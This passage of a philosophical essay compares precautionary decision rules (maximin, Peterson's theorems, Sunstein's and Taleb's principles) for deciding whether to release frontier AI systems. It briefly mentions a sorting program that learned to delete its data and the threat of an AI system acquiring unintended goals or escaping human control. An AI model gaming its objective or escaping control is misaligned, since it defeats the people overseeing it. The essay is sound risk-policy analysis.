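Loss of control over AI meets some of these criteria better than others. Researchers can describe a mechanism, in which training gives a system a goal its designers didn't intend, and they have seen small examples, such as the sorting program that learned to delete its data. Surprises are likely because nobody designs a model's internal workings piece by piece. But experts disagree enormously about the probability, and the precedents cover only individual steps toward catastrophe. This evidence seems enough to call the threat credible, but not to say much about how likely it is.

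For contrast, Hopster considers the fear that 5G phone networks will damage people's health. The feared harm is enormous, but there doesn't seem to be a credible scientific basis for it, so it fails the test. Hopster insists that a threat has to pass this test before its severity can justify acting on weaker evidence. Otherwise people could make up for a lack of evidence by imagining a worse harm.

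Resnik's criteria for plausibility, such as coherence and precedent, would probably give similar answers in these two cases. But he proposed them as part of a milder principle, that we should take reasonable measures against plausible, serious threats. By "reasonable" he means, among other things, proportional to the threat and cost-effective. A threat that passes the test might justify more monitoring or a smaller release, but anyone who wants to use it to trigger a prohibition needs a further argument.

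Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, raise two problems for any test of this kind. One is that if the evidence we require depends on how severe the harm is, we have to decide who judges the severity. An environmental regulator might consider the extinction of an Alaskan salmon species a disaster, while a construction company might not care. If anyone's judgement is enough, almost everything counts as severe. If we average everyone's judgements, the result may depend more on each side's entrenched interests than on the actual damage. This problem is smaller for human extinction, because people on both sides would die. It matters more for harms such as mass unemployment, where some people would suffer and others would profit.

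The other problem is how to combine a probability with our confidence in it. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that a food additive causes cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1% chance that this estimate is correct. Multiplying the two gives one in a hundred billion, so our doubts about the estimate make the additive look safer, which can't be right. If we instead set a separate threshold for each number, a tiny shortfall in confidence can outweigh a huge reduction in the probability of cancer.

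Hopster replies that we should multiply the two numbers after all, as long as we keep to one fixed outcome, the worst one that is realistic. The shakier the evidence that this outcome could happen, the less reason we have to take it seriously. That is correct when the evidence points towards danger, but Carter and Peterson's example is about evidence of safety. If there is a 99% chance that the assessor is wrong, we also need to know how likely cancer is in that case. Suppose it averages one in a thousand. The overall probability is then

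0.01 × 0.000000001 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00099

or about a million times the assessor's estimate.

Doubts about a warning make a catastrophe less credible, and doubts about a safety test make the upper bound less credible, so a critic who says that all the evidence about AI risk is poor gives reasons both for and against applying the disqualification rule. The calculation also depends heavily on the figure of one in a thousand, which is an assumption made for this example. Nobody can defend such a figure under Knightian uncertainty.

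### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, starting with the one he thinks is weakest. It is that Gardiner's principle is trivial. According to this objection, we should obviously pay a dollar to avoid a possible catastrophe, but real precautions cost much more, so the second condition fails and the principle doesn't apply.

Gardiner's comparison with insurance suggests a reply. Householders insure against fire without knowing the odds of one, because losing the house would be so much worse than paying the premium. They still care about the premium, so the comparison relaxes the second condition and makes the principle less trivial. For AI, we would then have to ask how much we would give up to avoid the risk, which the disqualification rule does not take into account.

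The second objection, which economists originally made against Rawls, is that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. Suppose one option almost certainly brings great wealth but has a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. The other has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option, which seems crazy.

Sunstein answers that this example includes probabilities, while the argument for maximin concerns cases where we have none. But he concedes that the objection has some force under bounded uncertainty, when we know, for example, that the chance of a truly terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%. An unqualified maximin rule could require us to eliminate that risk almost regardless of what we had to give up. The disqualification rule gives a better result here, because that range, if well supported, is below a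 limit of 0.1%. Still, the objection doesn't depend entirely on probabilities, since maximin also gives an absurd answer in Rawls's example of the guaranteed millionth, which contains none.

The third objection is that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist, because we can infer probabilities from people's choices, as Friedman thought. Sunstein replies that we could also infer probabilities from his Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean the dogs never face uncertainty.

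Sunstein considers the strongest objection to be that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities. He replies that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them. Hopster's reading offers a better reply because it requires only that the probabilities be unclear, which is common.

However, this reply makes the second objection harder to answer. Sunstein's defence against the charge of infinite risk aversion works best when we have no probabilities. If we extend maximin to cases where we have rough probabilities, as Hopster's reading allows, we have to explain why we ignore them. The tolerance limit doesn't remove this difficulty when the range runs from 0.001% to 0.15% and the benefits are large.

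*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance is a better foundation for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities. Risk-avoidance means paying more attention to worse outcomes even when we know the probabilities precisely, and the paper argues that a version of it can give extra weight to the worst case without ignoring everything else. If this is right, the case for precaution depends much less on how rare Knightian uncertainty is. But the argument also undermines the disqualification rule's focus on whether anyone can quantify the risk, because a precisely measured 0.09% chance of extinction would call for caution too.

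Sunstein doesn't conclude that we should reject maximin. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much we lose by avoiding it. We can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin favours a ban, but if we can easily bear the loss, we might reasonably allow the technology.

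He also worries about applying maximin repeatedly. A society might face a thousand potentially catastrophic hazards whose probabilities are unknown. If it spent heavily to eliminate even one of them, it might have nothing left for dangers that are less severe but have a 90% chance of happening.

Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains don't differ hugely, and following the rule doesn't mean giving up too much. Frontier AI meets the first condition if extinction is a realistic outcome of building it and not of refusing to build it. The promised gains are so large that the other two are doubtful. Sunstein says no simple rule works for the hardest cases. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more,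 and he includes AI among his examples. Those measures could include a prohibition, but his argument doesn't require one every time a developer fails to bound the risk.

### How the framing changes the answer

Even people who accept maximin can disagree about what it recommends. Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, concludes that its recommendations depend on how we frame the decision and which scenarios we count as possible, and that it is hard to find a principled way to exclude far-fetched ones.

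The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hansson's example of a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm land animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would work. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the outcomes are as follows.

| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
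|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst outcome is −17 if we add the iron acetate and −12 if we do nothing, so maximin favours doing nothing. But suppose we decide that the third column is too far-fetched to consider. The worst outcome of adding the iron acetate is then −5, so maximin favours adding it, even though our view of the other two columns hasn't changed. Similarly, a regulator who follows maximin might switch from allowing an AI system to banning it because one scenario now counts as realistic rather than far-fetched.

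Hopster responds to this sort of criticism by saying that the boundary may be vague, but there are clear cases on both sides of it. This is a fair response for 5G, but it is less helpful for AI scenarios close to the boundary, where a small disagreement about plausibility can decide whether a project goes ahead.

Maximin's recommendation also depends on how the worst outcome is described. If a regulator describes it as "this system causes human extinction", refusing the system rules that outcome out. If she describes it as "humanity goes extinct", refusing doesn't rule it out, because an asteroid could still kill everyone. Both options then have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives her no reason to prefer either one. To derive a prohibition from maximin, she has to count only the catastrophes that her decision could cause, or bring in probabilities.

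Hansson also warns that "local cautiousness may add up to global incautiousness". In an AI race, for example, each government might decide that its own worst case is facing a rival with much more powerful AI, and build a dangerous system to avoid that. Each would be following maximin, but together they would create the risk that the disqualification rule is supposed to prevent.

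## Can a rule that puts catastrophe first be consistent?

Maximin ignores probabilities, so it can recommend giving up a great deal to avoid a very unlikely disaster. A more moderate rule is to choose the option that is less likely to end in catastrophe, based on whatever we know about the probabilities. Peterson (2006) argues in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that this doesn't work either. He proves two theorems, each showing that a precise version of the precautionary principle contradicts other conditions that he thinks any reasonable decision rule should meet.

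### When two options are equally dangerous

Under the principle in Peterson's first theorem, we should prefer whichever of two options is less likely to end in catastrophe. If both are equally likely to do so, they are equally acceptable.

This conflicts with a condition that looks hard to deny: moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one always improves an option. Suppose a company has two plans for an AI project.

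| | Catastrophe | Small benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Revised plan | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Both plans have a 10% chance of catastrophe, so according to the principle they are equally acceptable. But the revised plan swaps the chances of the two benefits, which moves 30 percentage points from the small benefit to the large one, so according to the other condition it is better. We can't accept both conclusions.

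Stewart proves a more general version of the theorem by swapping two catastrophes instead of two benefits. Suppose one plan has an 8% chance of killing a million people and a 2% chance of causing human extinction, and another has these probabilities reversed. Each has a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the principle implies that we should be indifferent between them, which seems absurd.

The obvious fix is to drop the second part of the principle. A cautious person can choose the less dangerous option when there is one, and otherwise consider the benefits or the severity of the harm. Stewart accepts that defenders of precaution may want to do this. The disqualification rule doesn't include the second part, since it lets people rank the permitted projects however they like.

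### When one option is more dangerous

The principle in Peterson's second theorem applies only when one option is more dangerous than the other. It requires us to reject the more dangerous option if the possible catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and that option is "sufficiently more likely" to cause its catastrophe. Peterson thinks this principle is so weak that no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject it.

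To derive a contradiction, he adds an assumption about trade-offs, which he calls the Archimedean condition. It holds that if a good outcome becomes less likely, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe would exactly make up for the loss. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates this with four outcomes worth +10, +5, −5 and −10, each with a probability of 25%. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the average value by 0.5, and moving another ten from −10 to −5 restores it.

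Boyer-Kassem makes three objections to Peterson's argument. The first is that Peterson assumes we can list the possible outcomes, whereas precaution matters most when we can't. For example, the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer came as a surprise.

The second objection is that the Archimedean condition assumes we can weigh every outcome against every other. People who think some harms cannot be weighed against ordinary benefits have no reason to accept the condition.

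The third objection is that Peterson's principle compares options only by their most likely fatal outcome. Suppose engineers can repair a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. One has a single 10% risk of killing the repair team. The other could kill them in eight separate ways, each with a 3% probability, for a total of 24%. If we compare 10% with 3%, we would choose the second repair, which is much more dangerous. The disqualification rule avoids this mistake because an assessor has to bound the total probability of catastrophe.

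In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) argues that he can answer all three objections. In reply to the first, he says the decision-maker needn't know how likely or desirable the outcomes are, as long as someone with more information could rank them. Boyer-Kassem accepts this for likelihood but not for desirability, because even with more information we might never be able to compare, say, a species with a sum of money.

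### Stewart's version of the theorems

Stewart shows that both contradictions still arise without most of these assumptions. He assumes only that, for any set of options, we can say which ones are acceptable, and that there is always at least one. We needn't be able to rank all the options from best to worst, or to say which of two events is more likely. Two acceptable options needn't be equally good, since we may be unable to compare them.

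The two conditions of the first theorem still contradict each other in this setting. For the second theorem, Stewart replaces Peterson's trade-off assumption with a much weaker one. It requires only that there is at least one pair of options such that:

- both have the same possible outcomes, none of them negligibly unlikely
- exactly one of those outcomes is a catastrophe
- one option is sufficiently more likely than the other to cause it, but is still acceptable when these two are the only choices

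Suppose we count an extra percentage point as "sufficiently more likely". One AI project has a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of curing most cancers. Another has a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of curing most cancers. Both otherwise produce minor benefits. If you find the second project acceptable, you contradict the precautionary principle.

The proof is short because the assumption amounts to saying that the principle has an exception. This makes the theorem less surprising than it sounds, but it does show that a defender of the principle has to deny that even one such pair exists. Appealing to incommensurable values doesn't help her, since we can find an option acceptable without being able to compare it with the alternative.

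Stewart's answer to the problem of unknown outcomes is less complete. He says the list of outcomes can be vague and provisional, but doubts that precaution has any interesting use without one. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, suggests how this might work. Someone considering solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) could judge that such a radical intervention makes an unforeseen disaster more likely, even if she can't say what the disaster would be or put a number on it. We can make similar judgements about AI, for instance that a more capable system with the same safeguards is more dangerous. Stefánsson's impossibility results wouldn't apply if we couldn't make any such comparisons, but he thinks we are almost never in that position.

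### Can a defender reject the trade-off?

Boyer-Kassem's rejoinder, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), makes what seems to me the decisive logical point.

A person who accepts precaution can avoid the inconsistency by rejecting the trade-off assumption. On this view, the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, and the choice between them depends on how we value different outcomes.

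So the defender can be consistent, but only by holding that no benefit could justify a sufficiently large increase in the chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson thinks that refusing ever to trade catastrophic risk against ordinary goods is too implausible to discuss seriously. He points out that most people support AI research despite warnings of catastrophe, because it promises fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses. But this is weak evidence against the disqualification rule, since those people may think the risk is negligible or may be wrong to support the research.

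### What the theorems mean for a tolerance limit

Unlike both of Peterson's principles, the disqualification rule compares each project with a fixed limit, not with other projects. This prevents it from producing circular preferences. Suppose a regulator instead compares AI models with each other, and always prefers the safer one if the other is at least one percentage point riskier. Model B is a quarter of a point riskier than model A, but its benefits are large enough that she prefers it. She prefers C to B, D to C and E to D for the same reason. But E is a full point riskier than A, so she also prefers A to E, and her preferences form a circle. Stefánsson proves that any rule of this form can lead to such circles if it allows even modest trade-offs.

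A different problem with a fixed limit is that every part of a plan can meet it while the whole plan exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and ten companies each apply to run an AI system with a 0.04% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each system is under the limit, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 0.4%. A regulator would therefore approve all ten applications if it considered them separately but reject them if it considered them together.

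Stefánsson says this conflicts with a plausible principle: if you prefer one plan to another in every respect, and the respects don't interact, you should prefer it overall. He grants that violating the principle may not count as an inconsistency, but doing so creates a practical problem. To be sure of staying under the limit, a regulator would have to consider every system that anyone will ever ask her to approve. She could set one limit for all AI systems and divide it among the applicants, but she would have to guess how many there will be, and the first few might use up the whole allowance.

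The disqualification rule also differs from Peterson's principles in what counts as safer. Suppose an old system's chance of causing a catastrophe has a well-supported upper bound of 0.05%, and most engineers believe a new design is safer but can't show it. Peterson's principles favour the new design if it really is sufficiently less likely to cause a catastrophe. Even then, the disqualification rule permits the old system and prohibits the new one. If the engineers could show that the new design was safer, the old system's bound would apply to it too, and the rule would permit it.

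### Using catastrophe as a first filter

Another way to avoid Peterson's first contradiction is to choose the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe and consider ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. Both AI plans in the example have a 10% chance of catastrophe, so we choose the revised plan for its benefits. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha, 2023) extends a model of this kind to cases where a government has to divide its resources among several possible catastrophes.

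The model satisfies all the standard axioms of expected utility theory except continuity. Continuity implies that even the worst outcome is worth risking if the odds and the prize are good enough, so a rule that puts catastrophe first must reject continuity.

Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that the model can demand large sacrifices to avoid tiny risks of catastrophe. Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating in 2008, a few critics claimed that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. Courts dismissed their lawsuits, and a safety review found no danger. Stefánsson accepts that finding but doubts that anyone could be completely certain the critics were wrong. If abandoning the experiment would have removed even a minute risk of extinction, the model required abandoning it, no matter how valuable the physics.

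We could respond by ignoring risks below some limit, which brings us close to the disqualification rule. But suppose the judges' estimate is just under the limit, and one more professor siding with the critics pushes it just over. No benefit can now justify the experiment, although hardly anything has changed. If we make the limit vague to avoid this, we can imagine a long line of professors, each raising the estimate by an amount too small to matter. Then either our preferences form a circle, as with the five AI models, or we reach a point where neither going ahead nor stopping is permissible.

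One more professor without good evidence wouldn't change the result under the disqualification rule, but the rule still has a sharp cutoff. With a limit of 0.1%, a developer with a bound of 0.099% may proceed, while one with a bound of 0.101% may not, even if its system would save far more lives. A defender can reply that all legal limits have sharp cutoffs and that regulators need a workable rule. Stefánsson himself accepts that the two-step model may give better results in practice than calculations that require unavailable probabilities. But this reply only shows that the limit is convenient, which is no reason to refuse an exception when the benefits are extraordinary and the excess is tiny.

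### Trade-offs first, precaution second

Stewart suggests reversing the two steps. First, we consider every probability estimate we can't reasonably rule out, and keep only the options that have the highest expected value on at least one of them. Of these, we choose the option whose lowest expected value across those estimates is highest. Decision theorists call the first step E-admissibility and the second Γ-maximin.

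For example, suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units of value. Releasing an AI system to everyone would bring benefits worth 10 units. A limited release would bring 4 units and carry a tenth of the risk. Subtracting the expected harm from the benefits gives these values:

| Chance of catastrophe from full release | Full release | Limited release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9 | 3.9 | 0 |
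| 0.2% | −10 | 2 | 0 |
| 1% | −90 | −6 | 0 |

If we can't rule out any estimate between 0.01% and 1%, each option is best on some estimate, so all three pass the first step. Their lowest values are −90 for full release, −6 for limited release and 0 for no release, so we choose not to release the system. If better evidence lowers the top of the range to 0.2%, refusing is no longer best on any estimate, and we choose the limited release. If the top falls to 0.05%, full release is best on every estimate, so we choose it. The rule therefore permits more as evidence lowers the top of the range, and it allows a limited release before a full one.

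The first step can also remove a sensible compromise. If we took only the estimates of 0.01% and 1% seriously, it would remove the limited release for coming second on both, although many people would find that option attractive for the same reason.

Stewart's method differs from the disqualification rule mainly in letting large enough benefits justify a serious risk. If full release were worth 200 units, it would be the best option even at a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the method would allow it. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify a 1% chance of extinction will see this as a reason to put catastrophe first. Stewart acknowledges that strong supporters of precaution may prefer to do so.

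His method also needs a range of estimates. If we can't rule out any probabilities, the second step becomes ordinary maximin, and we again face Rawls's question of how much we care about the gains we give up.

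## Narrower principles for catastrophic, irreversible and ruinous harm

Much of the trouble with precaution comes from applying it to everything. One solution is to limit it to certain kinds of harm and use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for the rest. Three principles of this kind could apply to frontier AI, and they lead to quite different recommendations. They cover catastrophic harm, irreversible harm, and ruin, which is both total and permanent.

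### Catastrophic harm

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible.

People often fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, meaning its size multiplied by its probability. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 200 million people. The expected loss is 2,000 lives. A government that would spend heavily to save 2,000 people living below a failing dam might still treat a 1 in 100,000 chance of the pandemic as zero.

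Another reason is that politicians delay precautions because the burdens come immediately and the benefits may come long after the next election. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) illustrates this mainly with climate change. The benefits may come much sooner for AI, but politicians still get little credit for preventing a disaster.

The remaining reason is Knightian uncertainty, under which a regulator can't calculate the expected loss at all.

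Sunstein builds the principle in stages. Under the most modest version, regulators need only take the expected value of a catastrophe seriously, even if it is very unlikely. A stronger version also includes the knock-on effects. A pandemic that killed 200 million people would wreck economies and governments too, so the death toll alone would understate the loss. The next version adds a margin of safety, where a government pays more than the expected loss to avoid the risk, as householders do when they buy insurance. Under Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein is sometimes willing to accept maximin.

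The downsides of precaution matter in all of these versions. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case sometimes "causes far more serious problems than it solves". In his later work on Knightian uncertainty, he lists three ways this can happen: the precaution may be very costly or itself risky, it may remove large benefits or potential "miracles", or it may create new risks of unknown probability. A ban on frontier AI could plausibly cause problems in all three ways.

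Sunstein's principle therefore applies in conditions similar to those of the disqualification rule, but it allows a much more flexible response. The modest version would require a government to include extinction in its calculations, but might still let it approve the system. A margin of safety could mean more testing or a smaller release. Only the maximin version could forbid a system because nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, and the government would still have to consider what it would lose by forbidding the system.

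### Irreversible harm

Sunstein's other principle applies when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is. He says they should be willing to pay for an "option" to prevent the harm later. An option is a right you can use or ignore. For example, an investor might buy land containing gold that is too expensive to mine today, because owning the land lets her mine it if the cost falls.

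Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense. If you play tennis this afternoon instead of working, you never get the afternoon back. He thinks environmentalists who emphasise irreversibility mean one of two more specific things. The first is that it is worth making sacrifices to stay flexible while we are still learning. The second is incommensurability, which for Sunstein means that a loss such as the extinction of a species differs in kind from any gain, not that it is infinitely bad. This second idea doesn't favour any particular policy.

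The first idea leads to a policy that Sunstein sums up as "act, then learn". He is mainly discussing climate change, where acting means cutting emissions or preparing for warming before we know how bad it will be. The equivalent for AI is to hold back a system while we find out whether it is safe, although the slogan sounds like advice to release the system and see what happens.

Suppose a safe AI system would bring benefits worth 10 this year and 90 in later years, while a harmful one would cause a loss of 1,000. We don't know which kind we have, but if we wait a year we will find out. Let p be the probability that the system is harmful.

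If we have to choose between releasing it now and never releasing it, the expected value of release is

100(1 − p) − 1,000p

This is positive if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. So a person who cares only about expected value should accept quite a large risk.

If we can wait, we lose the first year's benefits, but we release the system only if it turns out to be safe. The expected value of waiting is

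90(1 − p)

Releasing now is better only if 10(1 − p) is greater than 1,000p, so p must be below 1/101, or about 1%. Being able to wait makes the acceptable risk about nine times smaller, even though the system's benefits and dangers have not changed.

| Probability that the system is harmful | Release now | Wait a year, then release if safe | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94.5 | 89.6 | 0 |
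| 5% | 45 | 85.5 | 0 |
| 20% | −120 | 72 | 0 |

If the system has a 5% chance of being unsafe, waiting gives up 9.5 in expected benefits but avoids an expected loss of 50. At 20%, waiting is also better than a permanent ban, because the system is still probably safe and we will soon know whether it is.

This advantage disappears if we learn nothing by waiting. After a year we would face the same gamble for a smaller prize, with an expected value of 90(1 − p) − 1,000p. At 5% that is 35.5, compared with 45 for releasing the system now. Anyone who would accept the gamble next year should therefore accept it today, and the acceptable risk goes back up to about 9%.

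Real research would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a year of testing exposes half of all harmful systems and never raises a false alarm, and the possible harm is a hundred times the loss from a year's delay. Releasing the system immediately is then better only if p, the probability that it is harmful, is below about 2%. Even a mediocre test therefore justifies a lot of caution when the possible harm is this large.

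Whether this argument supports delaying a frontier system depends on what people would do with the time. A pause is more useful if researchers spend it studying the system's internal workings. Some dangers may be impossible to discover without running the system. If harm arises from the way millions of people use it, we might learn more from a small release than from another year in the laboratory. But if the worry is that the system will escape human control, running it inside the company might already be the irreversible step.

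The argument also supports treating the publication of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) differently from other forms of release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually withdraw it, although it can't undo harm already done. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy. US environmental law makes a similar distinction. Agencies must discuss a project's "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources", and courts have insisted that they assess its environmental effects before making such commitments.

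This principle, then, would usually call for delaying frontier AI rather than prohibiting it. The calculation includes the losses from delay, some of which may also be irreversible, since regulation can itself cause irreversible harm, as Sunstein acknowledges.

### Ruin

The principle closest to the disqualification rule rejects this kind of calculation. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve precaution for harm that could spread through a whole system and destroy it permanently, such as human extinction. If an action might cause such harm, they say nobody should take it without "scientific near-certainty about its safety", whatever the benefits.

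Part of their argument is about repetition. A gambler who loses his entire fortune can't return to the table, so if he keeps risking everything on bets that he will probably win, he will eventually be ruined. If each bet has an independent probability p of ruining him, the chance that he survives n bets is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of ruin is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each release of a new AI system had a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction, the chance of extinction would be about 9.5% over 100 releases and 63% over 1,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

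That doesn't follow for a single release, which still has only a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. Taleb and colleagues would answer that if one such risk is reasonable, so is the next, and people can always describe the latest one as a one-off. This is a good reason to limit the total risk from all releases, as the regulator does by considering ten applications together, but it doesn't show that the total should be zero.

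They need another argument to rule out even a single small risk. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over the time it lasts, so they count ruin as infinite harm if the destruction lasts forever. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can compensate for the risk.

The neurologist Steven Novella calls this "too absolute", objecting that permanent harm isn't always infinite (The NESS, 2014). The extinction of a beetle species is permanent, but hardly anyone would give up all of modern medicine to prevent it. Taleb and colleagues restrict their argument to the complete destruction of a system or of something irreplaceable in it. This helps, but people could describe many ordinary losses in those terms.

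Treating an outcome as infinitely bad also makes it impossible to compare options that risk it. If extinction is infinitely bad, a 50% chance of it and a 0.001% chance of it have the same expected harm. A government choosing between them would need a further rule, one that accounts for probability, to justify choosing the safer option.

A finite but enormous cost would avoid this problem. It would also bring back cost-benefit analysis, with a very low limit on acceptable risk.

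### The dispute over genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues apply their principle to genetically modified crops but not, in most cases, to nuclear energy. They accept that a nuclear accident can be terrible, but scientists have studied the risks extensively and the damage from a small number of plants would remain local, so governments can weigh costs and benefits. If the world built enough plants for the harm to become global, the principle would apply.

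They argue that modified crops can spread and breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two. Farmers also grow the same few varieties over huge areas. In 2014, modified varieties made up almost 90% of US corn and 94% of US soybeans. They consider traditional breeding safer because changes happen gradually and in many places, so a harmful variety tends to die out before it spreads.

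Critics responded mainly to the biology. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015) noted that the paper was not peer-reviewed and objected to treating "GMO" as a meaningful category. If the label covers plants with very different traits, the danger of one doesn't show that the others are dangerous. The same goes for "AI", which includes both spam filters and frontier systems.

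Taleb, Read and colleagues answered Trevor Charles's criticism of the biology in their original paper by saying that they hadn't done a statistical analysis based on biological data (*Response to review by Trevor Charles re: Precautionary Principle*, 2014). Their original paper compares them to a probability theorist studying roulette, whom nobody would ask for qualifications in carpentry. This seems to me only half right. We can use probability theory to work out what happens to a gambler who keeps playing on a wheel with a fatal slot, but someone has to examine the wheel to find out whether it has one. Biologists have to do this for crops, and people who understand AI systems have to do it for AI.

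The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) was more sympathetic. He thought it made sense to treat global risks differently from individual ones, such as the suspected link between power lines and cancer, though he didn't think this settled what to do about genetically modified crops. He also mentioned Jon Baron's complaint that the precautionary principle shows omission bias because it ignores potential benefits. Taleb's answer, that benefits are bounded but the harm from ruin isn't, again depends on the claim that ruin is infinitely bad.

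The argument has had some influence outside academic journals. In *Risky Business*, Read (a co-author of the paper) and Burnham describe how the Supreme Court of the Philippines relied on the precautionary principle to rule against modified crops, and how scientists in the Philippines and America attacked the decision as "anti-science".

### Are AI releases repeated trials?

Taleb and colleagues don't discuss AI in the paper, but some of their reasons for worrying about crops apply to it. If thousands of products rely on one model, a flaw in that model can affect all of them at once, as a disease can spread through a single variety of potato. They also distrust technical fixes that add something new to a dangerous system, because these may create further risks. They prefer barriers that keep failures local. On this view, a company shouldn't build a powerful AI system to defend us against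 other AI systems if it could avoid creating the danger. AI systems whose failures would stay local would fall under ordinary risk management.

The argument about repetition is harder to apply to AI, because releases aren't much like independent spins of a roulette wheel. Successive systems often share methods, training data and safeguards, so if one is safe, that is some evidence that the next will be too.

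Suppose there is a 90% chance that a line of AI systems is harmless, and a 10% chance that every release in it has a 1% chance of causing extinction. The first release then has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, as in the earlier example. But the risk over 1,000 releases is about 10%, not 63%, because it can't exceed the chance that the line is dangerous. If we survive the first 100 releases, the chance that the line is dangerous falls from 10% to about 4%.

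Taleb and colleagues argue that a record like this doesn't show that the next trial is safe, and compare it to surviving a game of Russian roulette. They are right that it shows little about small risks. If every release independently had a 0.1% chance of disaster, we would still get through 100 of them safely about nine times out of ten. But the record is good evidence against a 10% risk per release.

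The risk per release may also change. If it starts at 0.1% and halves each time, the total never exceeds 0.2%, no matter how many systems companies release. If it starts at 0.001% and doubles each time, the total over ten releases is about 1%, and half of that comes from the last one. In that case, a good record with weak systems would be little evidence that a much more capable one is safe. Safer methods lower the risk and new capabilities raise it, so we can't use the formula alone to predict whether the risk from AI will rise or fall with each release.

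It isn't clear what counts as a trial. A single system might run for years in millions of copies, and some of the danger might arise during training, before any release. Counting only releases could leave out most of the times something could go wrong.

### One project under four rules

To compare these principles with the disqualification rule, we can keep the tolerance limit at 0.1% and suppose that the AI system in the earlier example could cause human extinction. The expected-value column represents the most modest version of Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle and assumes a choice between deploying the system now and never deploying it. The next column assumes that waiting a year would reveal whether the system is harmful.

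| Probability of harm that the evidence supports | Expected value | Option to wait | Ruin | Disqualification rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 0.05% | release | release | stop | release |
| between 0.2% and 0.8% | release | release | stop | stop |
| between 2% and 5% | release | wait | stop | stop |
| no defensible range | no answer | no answer | stop | stop |

The expected-value approach needs at least a rough probability, and so does a margin of safety, because the margin has to be added to an estimate. The maximin version doesn't need a probability, but it requires considering costs that the disqualification rule leaves out.

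Deciding to wait requires less information than the table suggests. In this example, waiting is the best choice whenever p is above about 1%, so someone confident that p is above that level doesn't need to know whether it is 2% or 60%. She does need some idea of how much a year of research would reveal. The disqualification rule doesn't depend on this, so it would stop a project even if nobody expected to learn anything from the delay.

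Sunstein's principles can also be stricter than the disqualification rule. A loss of 1,000 is only ten times the value of a safe system, which seems far too low for human extinction. If we raise the loss to 1,000,000, the acceptable risk falls to about 0.01% if the choice is between now and never, and about 0.001% if we can wait. A system with a 0.05% probability of harm would then be unacceptable under either calculation, although the disqualification rule allows it.

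The ruin principle gives the answer "stop" in every row, but it still needs a rough judgement about probability to separate genuine risks from those we can ignore. Taleb and colleagues treat some risks as "practically of probability zero", because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. Without this exception, they would have to forbid any action with the slightest conceivable chance of ending the world. Frontier AI has no comparable natural record, so a developer would have to reach near-certainty some other way. A well-supported upper bound of 0.05% would satisfy the disqualification rule, but Taleb and colleagues would still consider the risk unacceptable.

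## The objection that stopping is also dangerous

If stopping could itself lead to a catastrophe, a rule against unbounded catastrophic risks may forbid stopping too. This problem did not arise in the worked examples because refusing an AI system was worth zero and carried no risk of its own.

### When precaution forbids everything

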